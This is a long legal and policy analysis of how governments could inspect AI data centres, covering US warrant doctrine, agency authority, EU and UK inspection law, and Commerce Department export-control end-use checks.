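The first step, history, depends on when the legislature acts. In the Kansas case, Vratil asked whether boarding kennels were a new industry in 1991, when the state began regulating them. On that approach, AI data centres look like a new industry now, but will look less like one the longer Congress waits to regulate them.

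A company would reply that data centres have existed for decades. Hartz quotes another appeals court's doubt that the government can make an established industry closely regulated just by ordering inspections of it. Burger's car junkyard was also a fairly new kind of business, but it belonged to a junk trade that New York had inspected for at least 140 years. Data centres don't belong to an older trade with that kind of inspection history. I expect the dispute would depend on whether a court sees an AI data centre as a new kind of facility or as a data centre with different chips.

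Courts disagree about how important danger is. Hartz found that three federal appeals courts treat it as one factor among several, while a fourth seems to require it. The racks at the example site are no more dangerous than other heavy electrical equipment. The feared harm comes from the models, which might, for instance, help someone make a weapon, and it could happen far from the building. The danger may still count, because guns also do their harm away from the shop. Even Woislaw, who wants to confine the exception mostly to inspections that existed in 1791, would allow it for a business that is both unprecedented and inherently dangerous.

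An AI statute would still need findings that large training runs contribute to a serious risk and that supervising the sites would reduce it. In Hartz's view, Kansas similarly had to show that regulating training kennels would improve animal welfare, and a general concern for animals was not enough. Courts often respect a legislature's findings. In Dewey, the Court treated Congress's decision to include quarries in a law about dangerous industries as a finding that quarrying was dangerous. Officials' doubts can count too, and Vratil held it against Kansas that its attorney general and livestock commissioner had both opposed regulating boarding kennels.

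Drafters have the most control over how densely the sites are regulated. A law modelled on New York's junkyard rules could require large sites to register, list their accelerators by serial number and log every large training run, with criminal penalties for failing to do so. The duty to admit inspectors could not itself count as evidence of close regulation. Brennan called counting it "bootstrapping" in his dissent, and the majority in Patel also declined to count the inspection rule.

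The law would also have to define the regulated industry precisely. In 2023 an appeals court refused to treat charter-fishing boats as part of the commercial fishing industry when the government wanted to track them by GPS. At the example site, the landlord could argue that it is in the property business, and a company that only runs finished models could argue that it never trains any. Courts do not accept every such distinction, and one held that a rancher's dump truck belonged to the closely regulated trucking industry. The law would leave less room for these arguments if it covered sites above a stated number of accelerators and named both the landlord and the user of the chips.

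The need for surprise is the weakest step in the case for inspecting without a warrant. Nobody can remove 700 racks in an afternoon, so an inspector who wants to count them has time to get a warrant. An employee can delete logs in seconds, but could also do so while an unannounced inspector is signing in at the gate. Hartz saw a similar problem with the kennels, where an inspector who arrives by surprise still cannot tell whether the dogs ate that morning. Likewise, an inspector who finds the accelerators being used to answer users' questions cannot tell from this what they were used for last week.

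Warrants can also be quick to get. Both sides in the Kansas case agreed that it can take 15 minutes or less there. Even a full day's wait would end before a 28-hour training run finished.

The government must prove that warrants would not work, and courts look for evidence from practice. In a case about precious-metal dealers, a state examiner testified that only one dealer in three years had refused to show its records, and the state lost. An AI inspectorate that had never inspected anyone would have no such evidence. A careful federal statute could probably make large AI data centres a closely regulated industry, but the government would struggle to show that its inspectors need to enter without a warrant.

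### Inspecting with a warrant

A good warrant procedure makes it much less important whether AI facilities count as a closely regulated industry. Under Camara, an agency could plan to visit every site with more than 50,000 accelerators once a year, in random order. A judge would check that the plan was reasonable and that the site fell within it. The agency would not need to suspect the company of anything, and it could get the warrant before the company knew about the visit.

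In Patel, the Court suggested that officers could guard a hotel's register while a judge considered the hotel's objection. The equivalent for a data centre's logs might be a sealed copy that nobody may open until the judge decides.

Many companies would probably agree to the visit. In Kansas, no boarding or training kennel had refused a routine inspection since 2018, but refusing was a crime, so this record is weaker evidence of voluntary agreement than it looks.

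A warrant lets an agency inspect only what its statute already covers. OSHA could not use one to look for a large training run, because its statute concerns hazards to workers. A legislature would first have to give some agency authority over computing records, and it could write the warrant procedure into the same law.

### A safety inspector sees undeclared accelerators

Suppose such a law exists and requires companies to declare their accelerators. A technician at the example site complains about repairs on live electrical equipment, and the landlord and the tenant both admit an OSHA inspector. She sees rows of liquid-cooled racks in a hall that the building plans show as storage.

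An inspector who comes across accelerators may look at them and write down what she sees. Under the plain-view rule, an official who is lawfully in a place does not carry out a new search by noticing what is in sight. To seize an object, she would need lawful access to it, and it would have to be immediately apparent that the object was illegal or was evidence of an offence. Declared and undeclared accelerators look the same, so she would have to know how many the company had declared.

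Serial numbers could identify the equipment, but an inspector may not be allowed to look for them. In Arizona v. Hicks (1987), police entered an apartment after a shooting and moved some stereo equipment to read its serial numbers. The Supreme Court held that moving it, even a few inches, was a new search that required probable cause. On that reasoning, the inspector may read a label on the front of a rack but may not slide out a server to find one. If she has to open a rack to check the live equipment, she may read any labels this exposes.

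The officers in Burger could copy vehicle identification numbers because state law required records of those vehicles and parts. An inspector enforcing a law on accelerator records would be in the same position. The officers also found a wheelchair and a walker that had come from a stolen vehicle, and the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether seizing them was within the scope of the inspection.

The OSHA inspector's best course is to report what she saw to the agency responsible for the declarations, if confidentiality law allows it. That agency could then use her statement to apply for its own warrant. The agency should not have arranged her visit, because if officials had asked OSHA to find an electrical reason for it, the company could argue that the inspection was a pretext. In Burger, the Court noted that it had no reason to think the inspection was a pretext.

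Inspectors can gather some evidence without entering a site. In Dow Chemical v. United States (1986), the US Supreme Court allowed the EPA to photograph a chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant. An agency could count a data centre's turbines that way, but it could not see the server racks inside.

### An air inspector asks for computing logs

A state air inspector who has finished checking a data centre's turbines may ask the tenant which jobs its accelerators ran in the past month, but the tenant may refuse to answer. Under an air permit like the Chirisa one in Virginia, the inspector's right to copy records does not cover computing logs.

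The tenant could consent, but the consent would have to be voluntary, and giving in to an official who falsely claims a legal right to the logs does not count. The consent would also have to come from the right company. The Supreme Court has held that a landlord cannot consent to a police search of a tenant's house and that a hotel clerk cannot consent for a guest. By the same reasoning, the landlord at the example site can show inspectors its own turbines and electrical rooms, but not the tenant's servers, unless the lease gives the landlord shared control of them.

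An agency with subpoena power can instead issue a written demand for records. Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, reads Patel as requiring a chance to contest most inspection demands before any penalty. A company can contest a subpoena in court, though the court's review is usually light. Under United States v. Morton Salt (1950), the agency must have authority for the inquiry, the demand must not be too vague, and the records must be reasonably relevant.

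The air agency would be allowed to see some of the tenant's data, but only what is relevant to emissions. If the landlord's log records a turbine running for 100 hours in a month, comparing hourly electricity use in the tenant's halls with the supply from the grid might show that the turbine must have run for much longer. The federal EPA could probably obtain those figures, because section 114 of the Clean Air Act lets it require information from companies other than the turbine's owner. It probably could not get the job logs, because the model's name and the number of operations used to train it have nothing to do with nitrogen oxides.

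### Trade secrets and tenants' data

US law usually lets inspectors see trade secrets but restricts what officials can do with them. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a trade secret without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential business information from the public. Under the Clean Air Act, however, the EPA must keep emission data available to the public even if the company considers them secret.

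These protections can also stop one agency from helping another. The Occupational Safety and Health Act treats trade secrets found during an inspection as confidential but allows disclosure to officials carrying out that Act, which does not include an official who checks accelerator declarations. If the number of accelerators in the hall is a trade secret, the OSHA inspector may need separate legal authority to report it, which a statute could supply.

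Cloud customers have further protection under the Stored Communications Act, which limits what companies offering storage or computing to the public may give the government. Officials generally need a criminal warrant to get the contents of a customer's files. With an administrative subpoena, they can get basic account details, including the customer's name, payment method and types of service used. These details could identify an AI developer renting accelerators from a cloud company, but they would not show what the developer had trained. A landlord that only rents out space probably falls outside the Act, but it would rarely hold the customer's files.

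An AI developer's systems may hold users' conversations alongside records of its training jobs. If an inspector requested only each job's start and end times, number of accelerators and total operations, the request would exclude the conversations and the company would have less reason to fight it.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence. In Société Colas Est v. France (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that "home" can include a company's business premises. French officials investigating price-fixing had raided road-building companies in 1985 and seized thousands of documents without a judge's authorisation. The court accepted that the investigation had a legitimate aim, but found that the officials' powers were too broad and that there were too few safeguards.

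European courts look at the safeguards as a whole, and European law has no close equivalent of the "closely regulated industry" category. In Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic (2014), the lack of a warrant mattered because the company had no effective way to have a court review the inspection afterwards. A country could therefore allow AI inspections without warrants if companies could effectively challenge them in court afterwards.

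European courts also enforce limits on what inspectors may examine. In 2011 European Commission officials inspected the railway company Deutsche Bahn over its electricity pricing. The Commission had told its officials beforehand about a separate complaint against a subsidiary, and they found documents relating to it. The EU's highest court later annulled the follow-up inspections because the Commission's first order had not mentioned that complaint. Cyber-security inspectors who came to a data centre with undisclosed questions about training runs could expect a similar challenge.

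In the United Kingdom, officials need a specific legal power to enter premises against the occupier's wishes, and the statute that grants the power also sets its limits. Officials can use many of these powers without a warrant. Under a government code of practice, they should seek consent where practicable and usually give at least 48 hours' notice, unless that would defeat the purpose of the visit.

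Britain's 1974 health and safety Act lets safety inspectors enter a site at a reasonable time without a warrant, question people, and demand documents they need for an investigation. They may use these powers only to enforce health and safety law, so they could not use them to find out which model a rack was training. The Act also restricts what they may disclose.

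## Ways to extend an agency's authority to AI computing

A power of entry achieves little unless the law also imposes a duty that concerns AI. If Congress gave air inspectors the right to read every job log at the example site and changed nothing else, an inspector who found a training run of 10^26 operations could only record it, because federal law does not limit such a run or require the developer to report it.

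The law could require registration rather than impose a ban. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that governments should start with registration. US companies must register medical devices with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and pesticides with the EPA, but there is no federal register of AI models. Under her proposal, developers of the most advanced models would tell the government, in confidence, how much computation and data they used, what tests they ran and what risks they knew of. They would not have to meet any safety standard. An inspector could still compare the declared computation with a data centre's records, and the developer could face a penalty if the declared figure was false.

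Governments have five ways to bring AI computing within an existing agency's authority. They can read an old law broadly, pass a new one, lend one agency's powers to another's officers, get a company's consent in return for something it wants, or ask inspectors to report what they happen to see.

### Reading an old law broadly

The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 paper *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* examined whether the US government could use existing law to track and license AI chips and the training and release of advanced models. Its short answer was no, but it reviewed eleven groups of laws in order of likely usefulness.

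Section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President collect information from companies by regulation, subpoena or other means, and its text also covers inspecting their premises. The Biden administration used the Act to impose the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110, and the Commerce Department said it had begun requiring reports, including safety test results, by late January 2024. Until then, Commerce had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries important to defence, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. The Institute for Law & AI considered the public arguments against the order weak but noted that reporting with no end date was unusual.

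Section 705 outlived the order, but only under a short-term extension. Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A stopgap law signed that month extended authorities for defence production and funds the government until 11 December (The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026)). A House committee has voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would keep the Act going until 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few provisions that never expire, which include the power to approve voluntary agreements between companies but not section 705.

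The next two authorities on the institute's list are still in force, but both apply only where there is a foreign connection. Commerce has kept extending its export controls. On 16 November 2026 it issued an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips through overseas data centres, as Lau and colleagues report. But a US company that trains a model in Texas on its own chips exports nothing. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President investigate or block transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The Biden administration wanted to use it to make cloud companies identify foreign customers training powerful models. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests judges will not read its general wording broadly.

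The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used an old law to police data security. Its founding statute of 1914 now bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The FTC argued that careless data security was unfair, sued many companies, and settled most of the cases on terms that included outside audits. It can also demand confidential information for an industry study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The institute thought the FTC might help track the training of AI models, but doubted that a consumer-protection agency was suited to risks such as weapons development. The institute rated most of the remaining laws on its list, including a 1934 power to close radio stations in an emergency, as unlikely to be used.

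Broad readings of an agency's statute have been harder to defend since 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The decision ended the forty-year-old *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may learn from the agency's experience and must respect any discretion that Congress has given it. The case concerned on-site monitoring. A federal agency had told herring boats to pay for the observers they carried, although the statute did not clearly say that these boats had to pay. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether the statute allowed this.

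The major-questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle. It requires an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance to show that Congress clearly granted that power. In NFIB v. OSHA (2022), the Supreme Court blocked a rule that made large employers require Covid-19 vaccination or weekly tests. The Court reasoned that OSHA's statute covers workplace hazards and that people could catch the virus anywhere. An OSHA rule on AI training would be even harder to defend, because the virus did infect people at work, whereas a dangerous model could harm people who have never been near the facility.

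In *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* (June 2024), Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues made more than 80 recommendations for using existing statutes. *Loper Bright* was still pending, and they expected the Court to limit or overturn *Chevron*, but said they had not assessed how each proposal would fare in court. Their recommendations covered fields such as employment, housing and finance, where an agency can regulate AI because it already regulates the activity. It is harder to tell which agency's authority covers a training run, because the model's eventual uses may still be unknown.

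An agency can most safely read its existing authority broadly when it asks for something close to what it already collects. For example, the EPA could ask for electricity figures that help it check a turbine log, but it would struggle to defend a programme of visits to count training operations.

### Passing a new law

Congress can avoid these disputes by writing the duty into a statute and naming the agency that enforces it. The statute can also require companies to keep the relevant records, and it can give inspectors a right to see them, with any warrant procedure the Fourth Amendment may require.

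Several bills would give AI duties to existing federal departments. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would require incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The planned AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. A Senate bill from 2025 would put the Energy Department in charge of testing models trained with more than 10^26 operations and require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The example site would reach that threshold in about eleven and a half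 days.

These bills rely mainly on reports, tests and orders rather than visits, but they would still give inspectors claims to check. If a developer told the Energy Department that a model was below the threshold, inspectors could compare that claim with the chip-hours recorded at the data centre.

An agency given a new duty also needs money and staff to carry it out. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill that would make AI data centres above 50 megawatts report to the EPA authorises no extra funds. The EPA could fine an operator only once its report was six months late, and only after asking the operator to correct the failure.

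None of these changes is likely to happen quickly. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 while a Republican holds the White House, and the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Representative Lori Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, the Republican who wrote it.

### The European Union's AI Act

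The European Union has given AI duties to existing regulators on a much larger scale. Its AI Act requires each member state to set up or designate at least one market surveillance authority, a body that checks whether products on the market follow EU law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. By default, the regulators of products such as medical devices also supervise the high-risk AI in them, and financial supervisors cover AI that banks use in their financial services. Governments can choose their data-protection authorities to supervise AI in policing and border control.

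These authorities get their on-site powers from an older law, Regulation 2019/1020 on product checks. Article 14 lets them inspect without notice and enter any premises a company uses for its business. On its face, that would include a hall an AI company leases in someone else's data centre. The AI Act adds access to the documents and training data behind a high-risk system. Authorities can also get the source code, but only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have not been enough.

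Member states have been slow to name the authorities. The deadline was 2 August 2025, and *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* says that the European Commission, which published it, may take formal action against states that missed the deadline. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered 8 of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit, found that by 17 June nine countries had designated both of the required types of authority, twelve had done so only in part and six had named none.

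By contrast, the law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* reports that every member state complied. The two accounts may cover different things, because the firm expects the final list to include existing regulators in 38 product categories. A country can list many product regulators without having decided who will check AI, so the lower counts are the better guide to readiness.

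Ireland, which has many data centres, had named about 15 authorities to oversee AI by September 2025 (Euronews, 2025). One is the Health and Safety Authority, which already inspects Irish workplaces. It therefore has both AI duties and experience of industrial sites, a combination that US agencies lack.

But those duties concern AI systems and their uses. An authority might check whether a system's training data was suitable or whether people can override its decisions. It is not responsible for checking how many operations were used to train a general-purpose model. Most of its duties have also not yet begun, because the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

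The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, including those above the 10^25 compute threshold, through its AI Office. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, it can demand documents and information, and can evaluate a model through remote access or other technical means. Neither article gives it a right to enter a data centre, which the EU has in effect given to other bodies.

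The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, narrows that gap. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as a chatbot from a company that trains its own models. The Office can carry out on-site inspections for these systems. It must inform the national authority first, and must apply for a judge's authorisation where national law requires it. The judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether it is necessary. The Office can also ask a national authority to inspect on its behalf.

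It is unclear whether the AI Office could use such a visit to check the training run behind the chatbot. The Act lets the Office use what it collects for any of the Act's purposes, which include supervising models. But the Office's power to enter is part of its role in supervising systems, and it must tell the company the subject of the inspection. A company could cite the Deutsche Bahn judgment and argue that the Office had really come to investigate something else.

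### Lending or transferring authority

Once one agency has a duty to check AI computing, the law can let other agencies' inspectors do some of the work. US law offers two models.

The FDA can lend its authority to state and local health, food or drug officers by commissioning them as officers of the federal health department. They can then inspect under federal law, and the FDA can share confidential information with them. A 2002 law also lets the FDA use other federal agencies' staff at sites that both agencies regulate. If Congress gave Commerce a similar power for AI, a state air inspector at the example site could check the turbines for the state and the accelerator register for Commerce on the same visit. Commissioning inspectors could also remove the confidentiality problem that the OSHA inspector faced when she wanted to report undeclared accelerators.

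The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further by giving up some of its authority. Since 1959, the Atomic Energy Act has allowed states to take over, by agreement, the regulation of most radioactive materials within their borders, such as those in hospitals and industrial gauges. About 40 states have done so. Their inspectors enforce state law, while the NRC still regulates nuclear reactors, reviews each state's programme and can take its authority back. Congress could divide responsibility for AI data centres in the same way, giving a federal agency the largest training sites and willing states the rest.

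Borrowed inspectors may not know what to look for. Before 2009, Georgia state inspectors, some of them working for the FDA, repeatedly visited a peanut plant in Blakely and reported only minor problems. Salmonella from the plant then caused an outbreak linked to nine deaths. The FDA used its emergency powers to get the company's own test results, which showed that the company had found salmonella several times. The important evidence at a data centre is also in internal records that an inspector has to know to ask for.

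The states also have to agree. The Supreme Court held in Printz v. United States (1997) that Congress cannot order state officers to carry out a federal programme. A state that welcomed data centres for their tax revenue might decline to help, and the federal agency would then have to send its own inspectors.

Agencies usually need permission from Congress before they hand decisions to outsiders. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Communications Commission could not let state regulators make some of its decisions about telephone networks. The court accepted that a federal agency may use outsiders to gather facts. A court would therefore be more likely to let a state inspector count server racks for the Commerce Department than decide whether a company has broken federal law.

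### Consent in return for a contract, lease or permit

A government can also make inspections a condition of something a company wants. Businesses that do classified work for the US government already agree to security reviews by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, whose staff visit their sites and examine the computer systems that hold classified material. A similar clause for AI could require the company to declare its large training runs, keep records of them and show those records to a named agency.

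Procurement has the firmest legal basis. A federal statute lets the President set policy for federal contracts if the policy has a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing. The Institute for Law & AI considered this a lenient test and thought AI safety conditions would probably pass it. It also suggested barring contractors from dealing with companies that refused the conditions, and expected this to survive in court too. That may be too optimistic, because several federal appeals courts upheld orders blocking a Covid-19 vaccine mandate for contractors that was based on the same statute. A condition on how a supplier trains a model it sells to the government would be easier to justify than one on everything the company does. Conditions on grants would probably need legislation, because Congress controls federal spending.

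Leases of federal land could also extend an agency's authority. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease sites for AI data centres, and developers there would have had to evaluate the national-security implications of their models. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025, but his Energy Department has since chosen four of its own sites for AI data centres, so a later administration could still put inspection terms into new leases. A developer that rents space to other companies cannot consent to inspections for them, so the lease would have to require it to pass the terms on to its tenants.

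Tax breaks could work in a similar way. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would make tax benefits for data centres depend on meeting efficiency and sustainability standards. Congress could add a requirement to declare large training runs to such a bill. The Commerce Department already has a comparable arrangement with some foreign data centres, which accept checks in return for easier access to US chips.

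Permits are riskier, because a company needs a permit just to operate. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the Supreme Court said that a government can generally require access for health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit without paying the owner. But the condition must be closely related to the permit's purpose and proportionate to it. Under that test, an air permit could require electricity readings but probably not computing logs. The Kansas kennel ruling is another reason not to make a licence depend on consent to surprise inspections.

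A company can turn down any such bargain. A developer with its own land, private customers and no federal contracts might never have to accept an inspection clause.

### Observing and referring

The most modest option is to ask inspectors who are already on site to pass on what they notice. OSHA and the EPA have had an agreement to do this since 1990. An EPA inspector who sees an unguarded machine at a chemical plant can report it to OSHA, which decides whether to send someone. Under a separate agreement with OSHA, NRC staff are to pass on safety concerns but not act as OSHA inspectors.

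Agencies can usually sign agreements like these without a new statute, because each inspector stays within their existing powers. At a data centre, an air inspector could note the tenant's name, the number of generators and any building added since the last visit. If a company had declared a site of 140 megawatts but installed generators for twice that, someone should ask why, though the extra generators might only be spares.

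Inspectors can report only what they can see or what is already in records they are entitled to read, and only if they recognise that it matters. A short list of things to look out for would help, as long as it did not change where they go, which would make their visits a pretext. Trade-secret law may still stop them from passing on the most useful details.

Referral also requires an agency that can act on the report. The Commerce Department could act today on a report that restricted chips were leaving for a forbidden destination, but if an inspector reported an unusually large training run, no federal agency would have a duty to enforce.

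### Comparing the options

The table gives rough judgements for the United States. The times assume that the government wants to act.

| Option | Speed | Reach | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an old law broadly | Months | Mostly company records, sometimes premises | High, and higher for regular inspections than for a single request |
| Passing a new law | Years | Every site and company the law covers | Low if the duties and powers are clear |
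| Lending or transferring authority | Months if a statute allows it, otherwise years | No wider than the first agency's own powers, and uneven if states refuse | Low with permission from Congress, high without it |
| Consent through conditions | Months for new contracts and leases | Only companies that accept the bargain | Moderate for contracts, high for permit conditions unrelated to the permit |
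| Observing and referring | Weeks or months | What an inspector sees on an ordinary visit | Low unless the visit is a pretext |

A new law is the only option that could require every large AI developer to declare its training runs and provide supporting evidence. The EU's experience suggests that setting up enforcement is slow even after the law passes. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and more than five years later six countries had not named any authority to enforce it.

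Until Congress acts, contract conditions are the most promising way to obtain computing records in the United States. They can cover exactly the records an inspector needs, and a company that has signed the contract has little ground to object. Referral agreements cost little and could start at the same time, mainly to help enforce export controls. A federal statute could later strengthen both by creating a reporting duty, giving Commerce access to the records and letting it commission the state inspectors who already visit the turbines.

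## Inspections across borders: export-control checks and arms-control treaties

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already sends officials to find out where American technology has gone and what its buyers do with it, but only outside the United States. These visits are called end-use checks, and no other American inspection comes closer to checking AI chips. Treaty inspectors also cross borders. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends them into private factories, including American ones, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends them to nuclear sites. All these visits depend on consent, either from a company that wants American goods or from a government that has signed an agreement.

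### How an end-use check works

BIS can check a foreign buyer before it grants an export licence or after the goods have shipped. Each check concerns a particular transaction, not everything on the site. Suppose an American supplier has sold 5,000 accelerators to a data centre in Malaysia. Going by the process described in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), a check would have five steps:

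1. Targeting: a BIS specialist searches shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky shipments, and proposes this one.
2. Scheduling: the specialist notifies the Malaysian government, the company or both, and the officer who will make the visit arranges it through the US embassy.
3. Inspection: the officer goes to the data centre, looks for the accelerators, collects evidence such as photographs and shipping papers, and writes a trip report.
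4. Documentation: within five days of the check, the specialist enters the results and a recommended rating in BIS's case system, and a supervisor decides the final rating.
5. Reporting: if the result is bad, the specialist adds the company to a watch list, so that BIS screens its later licence applications more closely, and takes further steps that depend on the rating.

There are three ratings. A favourable rating means the buyer is using the goods as the licence and the export rules require. An unfavourable rating means the officer found signs of a breach, such as goods that had gone to another user. The specialist must then open an investigative lead. An unverified rating means the officer could not finish the check. The company may have refused to cooperate, or the officer may have been unable to find the goods or the company. The specialist can then nominate the company for the public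 Unverified List, which tightens restrictions on its purchases from the United States.

The unverified rating matters because an American officer in Malaysia cannot ask a judge for a warrant when a company refuses entry. BIS can only penalise the refusal, which works on a data centre that wants more American chips next year but much less well on a shell company that has already passed its chips to someone else.

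### The 2026 audit

The inspector general's auditors examined how BIS used end-use checks to enforce controls on exports to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. They did not study AI data centres. BIS refuses most licences for sensitive goods to those two countries, so its specialists mainly looked for goods that might reach Russia or Belarus through other countries. AI chips are smuggled in a similar way. In November 2025 US prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals with smuggling chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

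BIS completed 676 checks in those two years that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus:

| Fiscal year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both | 544 | 38 | 94 | 676 |

The auditors found problems with how the bureau chose which shipments to check. None of the eight specialists who chose them had carried out a risk assessment. One searched for transactions that were a year old, while another went back five years. They worked through millions of shipping records largely by hand and in spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack. Most of those interviewed did not know or use the bureau's own targeting guidelines. They learned of rule changes, including the first controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, by email.

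The records were also poor. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 of the 676 files and found that 111 lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence. That 71% can't be generalised to all the checks, because the auditors took every unfavourable and unverified file but only 25 of the favourable ones. When the auditors asked for more documents, specialists produced some for 79 of the 111 checks, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the trip report. Supervisors sometimes decided the final rating without seeing the photographs or emails that the officer had brought back.

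Most damagingly, BIS often failed to follow up on unverified checks. It told the auditors that a company with an unverified rating should go on the watch list within days. Of the 94 unverified checks, 15 never led to an entry on the watch list and 19 did so only after the auditors asked about them. One entry took 706 days. Only eight of the 94 led to a place on the public Unverified List. In one case the buyer had not answered BIS and had no premises in Hong Kong, its supposed base. The officer recommended listing it, but BIS did not. Officers lose their main leverage if companies can refuse a check without consequence.

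Punishing a company for a proven breach takes longer still. BIS opened 290 cases about Russia or Belarus in this period and had closed only seven. The auditors said a case generally takes four or five years. An AI company found to have used smuggled accelerators could train several generations of models in that time.

BIS agreed to four of the six recommendations but disputed how the auditors had measured its work. They had written that BIS checks less than 1% of the items exported each year. BIS replied that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm products, need no national-security check. This objection is fair, and a better measure would compare the checks with the number of risky shipments. But BIS has no reliable count of those, which was one of the auditors' complaints.

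BIS also pointed to its small staff. During the audit period it had 11 export control officers and one analyst, stationed in ten places abroad, and it sometimes sent pairs of agents from the United States to countries they did not cover. Together they carried out 2,988 checks of all kinds in two years, about 1,500 a year.

BIS argued that the checks worked, since almost 20% of those aimed at Russia and Belarus had ended without a favourable rating. That figure combines 38 unfavourable results with 94 unverified ones. Officers found signs of a breach in under 6% of these checks. Neither percentage measures how common diversion is, because specialists chose shipments that looked suspicious.

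The auditors and BIS never agreed on how many checks would be enough. The auditors wanted BIS to work out how many risky shipments it should check. BIS refused, saying that a target would push officers to hurry. The auditors replied that BIS already sets yearly targets for end-use checks in its performance plan, and that Congress had just given it money for more officers. I find the auditors more convincing, because an agency that does not know how many checks it needs cannot say whether 11 officers are too few.

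Some of these problems would be smaller at AI data centres. Large data centres are few and hard to hide, so inspectors would not have to search millions of shipping records to find them. Visiting each of the 99 data centres that Epoch AI covered in late 2026 would take fewer than 7% as many visits as the checks BIS makes each year. However, each visit would take much longer than confirming one delivery, and end-use checks do not cover the sites in the United States. Missing files and late follow-up would be just as harmful at a data centre, because a correct count of accelerators is of little use if it never reaches the person who decides on the next licence.

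### Chips in return for inspections

In October 2024 BIS published a rule that let approved foreign data centres, known as validated end users, receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each export (Federal Register, 2024). The scheme was open to data centres in countries where such chips need a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The host country's government also had to give the US government assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology.

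An applicant had to describe its security, list its current and potential customers, and explain how much computing its different uses would need. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, it also had to sign a statement agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials. Once approved, the data centre would report to BIS twice a year on the chips it held, when they had arrived, and how it and each customer were using its computing power. Officials could review the records behind those reports on site.

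These terms covered computing in more detail than any inspection power described so far, because a BIS reviewer could have asked who was using the servers and for what. The reports would still have been a weak check on training, because the rule called for a description of how the computing power was being used, and a data centre could truthfully have written "model training" without giving the number of operations.

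In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS made the scheme stricter through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It split the authorisation into a universal and a national version, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Companies based in a list of closely allied countries could apply for the universal one. The conditions that BIS published for both included:

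- a count of advanced chips at each facility every 1 February and 1 August, with an account of any that the company had lost, damaged, moved or resold
- a yearly statement from an accredited outside assessor that the data centre met a demanding federal security standard
- five years of records, and cooperation when BIS audited records and facilities
- no training of the most advanced models outside the listed allied countries without BIS's permission

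To check the last condition, export-control officers would have needed to know how much computation a training run had used, because the rule defined those models by a threshold of 10^26 operations. An AI regulator would need similar information. The yearly security statement, which came from a private firm that the data centre had to find itself, covered how well the data centre protected its chips and data, and would not have given BIS the amount of computation used.

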